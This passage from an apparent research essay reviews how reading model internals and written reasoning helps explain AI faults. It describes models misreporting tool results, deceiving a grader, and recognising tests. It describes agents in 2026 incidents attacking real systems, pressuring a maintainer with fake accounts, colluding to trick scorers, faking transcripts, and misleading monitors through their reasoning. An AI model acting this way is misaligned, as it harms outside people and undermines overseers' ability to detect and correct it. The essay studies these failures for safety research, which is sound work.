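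Going from a feature back to the text that produced it is harder. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning models on these documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, even though the stories seemed to be a convincing explanation. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did.

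The features led the researchers to the right theme, but the theme alone didn't cause the fault. Either the form of the examples or the fact that a language model had written them also mattered. A developer who filtered out stories about villains might lose useful text and still have a misaligned model. The experiment doesn't rule out that such stories matter in a model's original training, which is much longer than fine-tuning. It also used documents from a public collection in place of the models' real training data.

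Searching training data for the cause of a fault is easier when a model's internal states point to a specific defect instead of a theme. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's internal states helped Anthropic's researchers trace replies in the wrong language to faulty training examples. Finding examples that fit an explanation is good evidence for it, but a full test would be to retrain the model without them and check whether the fault goes away.

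## Evidence from released models and real incidents

The evidence from released models comes from cases in which a model did something odd or harmful and somebody had to explain it. Because nobody planted the fault, there is no known answer to check the explanation against. Anthropic has published several cases in which its staff read a model's internal states to find the explanation. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real people and computer systems during security tests, and the teams that investigated had very different access to the models.

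### Russian replies to English questions

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one conversation with a Russian reply using a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that puts internal states into words. The user had mentioned vodka, but that does not seem to have triggered the Russian reply. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the model reached that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

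They then counted the languages named in the descriptions for five conversations, each of which had switched to a different language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote anything in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. So the autoencoder wasn't just prone to bringing up foreign languages.

According to the descriptions, the model persistently treated the user's first language as "really" Russian, often before the prompt gave any plausible clue. This made the researchers suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated a foreign-language prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's native language from slight traces in the English. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

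The readings led to a likely cause, but there may have been a quicker way to find it. A developer who saw the model answer English questions in Russian could have searched the training data for English questions with Russian answers, using only a program that identifies languages.

In another case, Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer to a maths problem, such as 48, even though its written working kept arriving at 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers, and they used readings of its internal states to investigate that explanation.

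### A tool result the model ignored

Automated tests before the release of Opus 4.6 showed that it sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus told the user that the answer was 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. The system prompt included a statement that users couldn't see tool outputs, but it also included an instruction to report results accurately.

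The reply alone doesn't show whether the model overlooked the tool's answer or deliberately misreported it. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 in advance and returned to that figure in its reply. They also referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the position where the model gave the wrong report, not in the tokens just before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

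The researchers checked this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem. This feature influenced the model's final answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's output.

The two instruments work differently enough that their agreement is good evidence that the model relied on its own earlier answer. But the graph doesn't confirm the claim about deception. That claim depends on finding no suspicious descriptions at earlier positions, and natural language autoencoders can miss things, as they did in the blackmail scenario. An evaluator could also test part of the explanation without reading the model's internal states, by giving it a problem it can't solve without the tool and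 checking whether it reports the tool's result.

### A false statement for the grader

The next case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described at the time as its most capable model. The model had to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway, and its script set a variable declaring that it had not. Descriptions of the model's internal states contained explicit reasoning about a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead it, though the model wrote none of this down.

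A careful reader of the script could have caught the violation and the false declaration without reading the model's internal states. The readings also suggested a motive, that the model was writing for an imagined grader. This matters because such a model may behave differently when it expects no grade, but the script cannot confirm the motive. The best support comes from the experiment on Opus 4.6, where changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description made the model more likely to give an odd number. This shows that descriptions can capture what a model has registered about its reward, though the experiment used a different model and an artificial task.

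Anthropic's staff chose which of these cases to publish. They haven't reported how many puzzling behaviours they examined with the same instruments and failed to explain, so the handful of successes could come from five attempts or from fifty. No second team tried to explain the same behaviours without readings, though Karvonen and colleagues did something close when they asked older Claude models to guess the causes of four published cases. The guesses were often right. The cases are best seen as proof that readings can lead to a correct explanation of a real fault. They don't show how often this happens or how much time it saves.

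### Tests that a model recognises as tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured only one unstated property, evaluation awareness, across many tests of a released model. They counted a response from Opus 4.6 as aware if a grader found signs of awareness in any of 50 sampled descriptions. The grader had to distinguish descriptions indicating that the model recognised a test from those that only noted the format, such as that of a chemistry exam question.

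They applied this measure to seven evaluations of alignment and nine of capability. More than 5 percent of responses counted as aware on 10 of the 16. In seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Written awareness passed 5 percent only in the scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer. Even in that scenario, the model wrote nothing about a test in some responses while the descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

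The measure rarely found awareness in ordinary use, and it flagged only two of the 50 coding sessions from inside Anthropic. That is 4 percent, but with so few sessions the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 14 percent. An evaluation on which the measure flags 6 or 7 percent of responses may therefore be no different from ordinary use. Small grading errors also add up, because one flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a response. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and its errors were independent, about 5 percent of all responses would be flagged by mistake. Large differences between evaluations are more trustworthy than any single percentage, and the researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

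An evaluator could instead show the model the conversation and ask whether it came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer descriptions of internal states for two reasons. A model that is asked can look back over the whole conversation and notice clues it missed at the time, and a deceptive model could lie. The model that writes the descriptions is given only one internal state, so it has less room to add its own inferences, although it still could.

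Evaluators can use the measure to identify which test results to distrust, but not to determine how the model would have behaved if it had believed the situation was real. They would still need to run a more realistic test, or use steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Four investigations of real attacks

In the 2026 incidents, investigators largely knew what the agents had done. They wanted to know why, and above all whether the agents had understood that their targets were real. A transcript stores only text, so reading the model's internal states means running the model again on that text and recording its activations, which requires access to its weights.

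Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, published in September, examines attacks that Claude models carried out in the company's own security tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar incident in July for the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models and where the incident happened. The other two investigations concerned an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out one with Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI carried out the other and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

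| Investigators | Internal states | Written reasoning | Access to the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Read with two instruments | Full | Could rerun it |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | No readings reported | Full, with summaries for some runs | Could rerun it |
| METR and Redwood Research | No readings reported | Full, for about 1,300 transcripts | Couldn't query it |
| OpenAI | No readings reported | Full | Quarantined its weights |

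#### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic found four incidents, all during capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic considers the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout the incident, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

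In July, Anthropic accepted this reasoning and reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, the company withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The company changed its mind mainly because of experiments with text. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions. The model could tell what the evidence meant, but during the task it mostly explained it away.

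The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue. When it was about to commit to the upload, they gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90 percent of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

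Anthropic then read the model's internal states with a natural language autoencoder and with the template lens, which measures how closely a state resembles the average state that precedes a given word. With the lens, Anthropic found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in matched sentences. The autoencoder's descriptions contained signs that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions (19 percent) for which the model described it as a simulation in its reasoning.

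Both results suggest that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but neither is strong evidence. The difference measured with the lens is small, and Anthropic reports no matched comparison for the 19 percent. Also, a description that calls the network real might reflect the describing model's own judgement. That model normally starts as a copy or an earlier version of the model under study, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 tended to recognise real systems when they saw the evidence out of context.

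The researchers also checked the descriptions of Mythos 5's answers to their questions for signs of rationalisation, and found stable signs for 103 of 2,430 answers (4 percent). One description read "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this might simply describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its targets were simulated.

In a second incident, which involved an unreleased research model, Anthropic could compare two groups of answers. It found the same sort of signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack real targets but then carried on. It found no reliable signal in answers in which the model accepted the targets were real and stopped. This second group may have been small, because the model said it wouldn't attack real targets in 225 answers and carried on in all but 15 of them. If the group had 15 answers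 and the same true rate of 10 in 210, it would contain no signal about half the time, so finding none would be weak evidence that the groups differ.

In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote openly that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission to attack. Anthropic tested this assumption by adding a notice that forbade access, and the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's system fell from about 69 to 23 percent. An explicit note from the operator reduced the share to zero.

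Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Both conclusions would hold without the readings of internal states, which the company calls inconclusive on their own. It says it trusts a model's written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

The company's testing before release also gave no warning of misalignment this severe. By then it had used natural language autoencoders in the audits of at least two earlier models. But it had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, and the autoencoders can't show how a model will react to a situation in which it hasn't been tested.

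#### The UK incident

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access in the UK tests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the institute's first account, in which it counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts and left open how far the model had recognised that its targets were real people. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

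Järviniemi and colleagues investigated that question using the model's full written reasoning, without reading its internal states. When the record of a task grows too long for the model to process, the software replaces it with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the maintainer.

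When the researchers added about four statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in all 25 runs when they added all 16 statements. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

They also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every bad argument favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to go on. From this one-sidedness and the gap between answers and actions, the researchers inferred "motivated reasoning", much the same diagnosis as Anthropic's. (Anthropic shared findings with them and published a separate analysis of the UK incident.)

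Both the written reasoning and the answers come from the model under investigation, and the researchers say it is unclear how to verify either. Reading the model's internal states might one day fix this weakness. But the researchers also say they couldn't have understood the incident at all without the written reasoning.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell whether these models had become better behaved or just better at recognising such tests. Readings of internal states would have been most useful here. Someone with the weights could use steering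 to suppress the models' awareness of being tested and see whether the attacks returned.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a security benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

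The agents were frank in their written reasoning. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, so they worked together on ways to trick the program that scored them, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They knew this was outside their task. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and continued. According to Redwood Research's version of the investigators' report, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in.

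Some agents also researched how to falsify their own transcripts. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, though Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, describes all of these as easily noticed tests. The agents discussed the faking openly in their reasoning, so investigators could detect the intention without reading internal states.

The investigators' main difficulty was the volume of material, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A natural language autoencoder would have added to the volume, because it writes about 500 tokens for each internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A probe that flagged suspicious passages would have been more useful, but someone would have had to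 train it for that purpose.

OpenAI's investigators reviewed reasoning, actions and outputs from training and from the incident. They identified four problems: cheating for reward, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking over one another's goals. They found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. So they could trace the behaviour back to training using text alone.

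OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It improved that system with the benefit of hindsight, so that estimate is optimistic. But the earlier monitors were not running on these evaluations, and one OpenAI team had noticed the agents' messages in late May. Better tools for reading internal states would not have fixed either failure.

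The aftermath fits Greenblatt's argument that evidence of misalignment has to be behavioural to persuade people. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and cited no internal readings in its public explanation.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning helped the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, but it misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterward. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

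Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor takes far fewer resources than reading internal states, but it won't always work. In the incident with the research model, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't written about the harm in its reasoning. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, but would still miss a harmful action that looks innocent and that the model never explains.

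Written reasoning can also omit the relevant thought. Järviniemi and colleagues examined runs in which models continued the attack on the maintainer. In 43 to 89 percent of these runs, depending on the model, the written reasoning never mentioned possible harm to real people or systems. The models may not have considered the harm, or they may have considered it without writing it down, and it's impossible to tell which from the transcripts.

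Evaluation awareness shows a similar gap. In the 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the challenge was for, it said an alignment test in 45 percent of its answers. Part of the difference must come from the question, which prompts the model to consider something it may have ignored while working. Readings of its internal states during the task could show how large that part is.

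Pachocki's statement that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring written reasoning implies that such gaps are growing. The UK results don't settle whether they are. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's newer models also wrote more about alignment tests than Mythos 5 did. But these figures cover only what the models wrote, and the amount left unwritten could have grown too.

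More frequent suspicion still makes the models harder to evaluate. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it so often took its environment to be a simulation. In the 100 challenges, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, compared with 7 percent for Sol. It might have acted differently if it had taken the environment to be the real internet.

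If written reasoning reveals less in future, even a weak instrument will become more valuable. For example, if there are 1,000 faults and the reasoning reveals 900, an instrument that detects 20 percent of the rest adds 20. If the reasoning reveals only 500, the same instrument adds 100. The instrument is no more accurate in the second case, and its false alarms take just as long to check.

Developers are currently in the best position to measure how far a model's reasoning departs from its internal states. Outsiders have been negotiating for more basic access. Järviniemi and colleagues had only summaries of the reasoning for 500 of their 600 runs of Mythos 5 in the simulated challenges, so they used those runs to count the model's actions and the other 100 to study its reasons. Anthropic has since withheld its newest model from the UK's pre-release tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic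 Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

An agreement with Anthropic gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from the major developers, and that METR wants outside experts to be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Training data would help investigators trace a fault to its source, as it did with the Russian replies. Running the model would let them do the kind of experiment from which Anthropic and the UK researchers learned most about Mythos 5, even without reading its internal states.

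## What legibility costs in performance

A developer who wants a legible model may have to accept a less capable one, spend computing power on reading an ordinary one, or give up training methods and designs that would make readings or written reasoning less informative. A simple probe adds almost nothing to the computing power needed to run a model, while one family of very readable language models needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary ones.

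### An older dispute about accuracy

Researchers were debating whether accurate models have to be opaque before chatbots became popular. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that in many cases they don't. When the data is a table of meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and number of past offences, a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a complicated model. Rudin also objected to explaining an opaque model after the fact. An explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, so any simpler one must be wrong in some cases.

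Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images and text, because a single pixel or token means little by itself. In 2020, Koh and colleagues offered a compromise, the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of concepts that people have chosen and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the answer is a grade for arthritis severity. If the model predicts a bone spur that isn't there, a doctor can correct that concept and the model recalculates the grade.

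These networks graded knee X-rays about as accurately as ordinary ones and were slightly worse at identifying bird species. But people had to label the training images for every concept, and the network couldn't use anything in an image that no concept covered. Listing the necessary concepts is manageable for knee X-rays and birds, but nobody can list in advance all the concepts a chatbot needs.

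Language models therefore reopened the dispute. The essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* sets out both positions. Pessimists point out that ordinary models store many concepts in the same neurons because this is efficient, so a model that isn't allowed to do this should be less capable for the same computing power. Optimists reply that the concepts that help a model predict text may be largely the ones people use, in which case readable models would lose little. Simple probes find many human concepts in ordinary models, which gives the optimists some support. The essay treats the question as open, and researchers have tried to measure the loss.

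### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent concepts from overlapping. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and a weight of zero in it acts as a missing connection. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron could then exchange information with only a few others, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

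To measure how readable the results were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in the programming language Python. In one, the model has to close a quoted string with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, which they call a circuit. They froze the rest of the model at its average activity, so that it carried no information about the particular example, and kept removing pieces as long as the loss stayed within 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right completion a probability of about 86 percent. Then they counted the remaining connections, because a circuit with fewer connections takes less work to understand.

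The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Freezing only these circuits badly damaged performance, so the models did depend on them.

The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

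A second circuit shows how this could help an evaluator. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. To do this, it averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. With two open brackets, the average is 0.1 in a text of 20 tokens but only 0.02 in a text of 100. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough list would make the model leave out the second bracket, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. A tester could have found this fault by trying lists of many lengths, without examining the model's internals, but the researchers knew from the circuit which kind of list to try.

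The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. Some of the inefficiency comes from the training method, which leaves many neurons permanently inactive, and the researchers expect to reduce it. The rest comes from hardware. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On the widely used H100, the circuits designed for such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Sparse models can't make good use of the fast circuits because their weights are scattered among zeros. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately, so Gao and colleagues conclude that such models can never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

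The researchers also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while leading models have many billions. Even small circuits take time to understand. The researchers studied three closely, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

Sparsity seems to make individual weights readable, as well as circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. But the sparse models tested are small ones that write code or simple stories.

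Gao and colleagues would like to build a series of sparse models, up to about the level of GPT-3 (a model from 2020), and use what they learn to interpret ordinary models. They don't propose selling the sparse models themselves. They have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A developer could build such a companion for one important subject, such as deception, and keep the efficient model for its customers, so that only the companion would be less efficient. So far the method has been tried on toy tasks with four-layer models, and the second of the two published examples worked less well than the first.

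### Building a model around named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has extended the concept bottleneck beyond knees and birds to language. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduces a language model with 8 billion weights that splits its internal state into three parts. The first holds about 33,000 concepts that the company labelled in advance, and the second holds about 100,000 that the model learned without labels during training. The third, called the residual, holds whatever fits neither, so the model doesn't have to discard information that nobody has named.

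Each part adds to the score of every possible next token:

score = contributions of labelled concepts + contributions of discovered concepts + residual

Suppose the token "dose" has a score of 5.0, of which 3.0 comes from a concept for medicine, 1.2 from one for giving instructions and 0.8 from the residual. Removing the medicine concept lowers the score to 2.0, and the model will probably choose another token. Because the contributions add up, an evaluator can calculate the immediate effect of removing a concept without running an experiment. In an ordinary model, a change to one feature passes through further layers, and the result is hard to predict.

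On text the model hadn't seen in training, concepts accounted for more than 84 percent of the contributions. Removing the residual had only a small effect on scores in several standard tests. These results are encouraging, but an average over ordinary text could hide a rare behaviour that depends mostly on the residual.

It is less clear how much performance Steerling-8B gave up for its legibility. Guide Labs reports that it beats LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B on the average of seven benchmarks, after less training than either, and that it comes "within range" of models trained with 2 to 10 times as much computing power. So it does worse than some models of its size. But those models saw more text, and every model in the comparison differs from Steerling-8B in its data and design as well as in its concepts. Measuring the effect of the concepts alone would require training the same model on the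 same text with and without them. The models that Steerling-8B beats also date from 2023 and early 2024, and were no longer a demanding standard by 2026.

Even so, the penalty looks far smaller than for weight-sparse models. One reason is that less of Steerling-8B is readable. A forum discussion, also titled *Steerling-8B*, describes the design as essentially a sparse autoencoder inserted just before the model's output, with an extra training goal that matches its features to labels. The writer worries that a model trained this way could look interpretable even if the named concepts had no effect on its decisions.

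That worry seems too strong if taken literally, since the concepts feed directly into the scores and removing a concept changes the scores. A weaker version is harder to answer, because the layers before the concepts are as opaque as in any other model. Suppose a model recommends a brand of headphones because its training rewarded it for favouring that brand. The concepts might correctly show "headphones" and "recommendation", while the reason for choosing that brand stayed hidden in the earlier layers. An evaluator would learn only the answer's topic, which is usually clear from the answer itself.

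The case for easier correction rests mainly on the developer's demonstrations. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes how an auditor finds the concepts that contributed most to a harmful output, traces the output to the training documents that shaped it, and then suppresses those concepts while the model runs. In one example, the harmful output is a set of instructions for making explosives. The company presents the procedure as a replacement for fine-tuning, which it calls slow and often expensive. But in the experiments on ordinary models, a prompt or about a hundred training examples often worked as well as steering. A few chosen examples can't show that Steerling-8B does better, or how much ordinary chemistry the model loses when an auditor suppresses the concepts behind explosives.

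### What it costs to read an ordinary model

Most developers will read the internal states of models they already have, and the tool that needs the least computation is a probe. If an internal state has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications for each token, while a model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion. Even a probe on each of 32 layers adds less than 0.002% to the model's work. Collecting labelled examples, choosing a threshold and refitting the probe after each round of training will take far more work than running it.

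Natural language autoencoders are at the other extreme. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing the state at every token of a reply would require generating about 500 times as much text as the reply itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 positions to measure evaluation awareness, which produces about 25,000 tokens, or five times the length of a 5,000-token reply.

Few evaluators need to read everything so closely. Suppose a probe checks every conversation and flags 1 percent of them, and the autoencoder then describes 50 positions in each flagged conversation. If reading a flagged conversation takes five times as much compute as producing it did, the average extra compute is 5 percent (0.01 × 5). However, the autoencoder never processes a conversation that the probe missed.

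A developer can also adjust how much it spends on reading a model's internal states, looking more closely when the model behaves strangely and stopping when money runs short. But the performance penalty of a readable architecture applies to every answer the model gives, including the great majority that nobody will inspect.

### Keeping written reasoning informative

Written reasoning also costs money, because a model has to generate it token by token. This gives developers a reason to train models to reason more briefly, which leaves a monitor with less to read. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, gave developers a way to track this loss. A language model rates reasoning on legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer). Their use of "legibility"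 concerns only the written text.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used these ratings to find out what is lost when a model's reasoning is shorter. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach correct answers with less reasoning. Both ratings run from 0 to 4, and the researchers combined them by taking the square root of their product. A text rated 4 for legibility and 3 for coverage scores √12, or about 3.5.

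On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the average length of the reasoning fell by two-thirds, from 71 sentences to 24, while the score fell only slightly, from 3.79 to 3.48. A small average drop can still include a few answers whose reasoning lost the one sentence a monitor needed.

The researchers then tried to win back what the monitor had lost without giving up the savings. They had the model answer each question several times, and rewarded reasoning that made its own answer easier to predict:

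reward = (1 / length of answer) × [log p(answer given its own reasoning) − log (average p(answer) over all the reasoning texts)]

If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning, and an average probability of 0.4 across all the reasoning texts for that question, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If the answer is equally likely whichever text comes before it, the reward is zero, because a monitor that has read the question learns nothing more about the answer from the reasoning. The model could earn this reward by developing a private code between its reasoning and its answers, so the researchers penalised it for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning. Training also concentrated on the least informative texts, so the model gained nothing by improving those that were already clear.

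This method recovered 56 percent of the lost score on the science questions and kept 80 percent of the saving in tokens. The reasoning grew from 24 sentences to about 35. On competition mathematics, the method recovered only 24 percent of the loss and kept 73 percent of the saving. On the two other test sets, the model's answers were at least as accurate as before. But a much cruder method that simply rewarded longer reasoning was competitive with this one. In this experiment, the developer recovered information mostly by having the model write more.

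Length explained much less in two other experiments. Anwar and colleagues took a model that had learned to deny defects in a product and to keep its reasons out of its written reasoning. After training with the new reward, it denied defects in 25 percent of the relevant cases instead of 56 percent. A monitor caught 93 percent of the remaining denials, up from 40 percent, and the reasoning was no longer than before. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks while hiding it from a monitor. Training with the new reward raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1 to 37 percent. The reasoning also became about four and a half times as long, but rewarding length alone raised the share caught to only 4 percent.

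The benefit extended to internal states. For a 7-billion-weight model responding to harmful requests, a probe on its internal states became better at predicting whether the finished answer would be safe. The probe's balanced accuracy on one benchmark rose from 71 to 80 percent, while the model's reasoning became about a tenth shorter. Some extra training may therefore sometimes give a developer a more readable model. It is unknown whether the gains would last through further training for other purposes, or hold for a model that is trying to evade the monitor. The method also takes a lot of compute for agents that work in many steps, since it needs several attempts at each step.

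OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, raises another option, which is to use a smaller model that reasons at greater length. It may match a larger model that reasons briefly, and reveal more of its reasoning. If the smaller model costs a fifth as much per token but writes eight times as many tokens, each answer costs 1.6 times as much, and customers may have to wait longer. That increase is noticeable but small compared with a hundredfold penalty, and the developer doesn't have to invent a new kind of model.

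A developer that doesn't train on a model's reasoning, or keeps its probes out of the training process, gives up feedback that might have improved the model. Nobody outside the company can see how good the model would have been with that feedback.

### Reasoning in hidden states

A growing body of research tries to have models reason without words. In latent reasoning, a model feeds the internal state from its last layer directly back in as its next input, instead of choosing a token at each step. It repeats this a few times, then writes an answer.

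Reasoning in internal states is attractive partly because they can carry more information than tokens, as *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains. A token chosen from a vocabulary of V tokens can carry at most log₂ V bits, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. An internal state with 4,000 numbers could carry 4,000 bits even if each number held only one usable bit. A model that reasons in tokens has to compress its intermediate results to fit the smaller capacity at each step. The same paper cautions that the extra capacity of internal states may also fill up with noise and accidental patterns.

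*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) collects cases in which the greater capacity of internal states, compared with text, seems to help. Latent reasoning can beat written reasoning on problems where a model has to explore several possibilities at once or reverse an earlier choice, plausibly because a written step commits the model to one option while an internal state can keep several open. Ordinary models' internal states also often indicate whether an answer will be correct before the written reasoning reaches it, so a developer can sometimes stop the reasoning early with little loss in performance.

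In small models, however, the advantage of latent reasoning is mainly speed. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared versions of a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of questions each version answered correctly. CODI and SIM-CoT both train a model to reason latently, and SIM-CoT also trains a decoder that translates each hidden step into words.

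| Version | School mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 25.5 | 68.3 |
| Written reasoning | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Latent reasoning (CODI) | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| Latent reasoning (SIM-CoT) | 56.1 | 64.4 |

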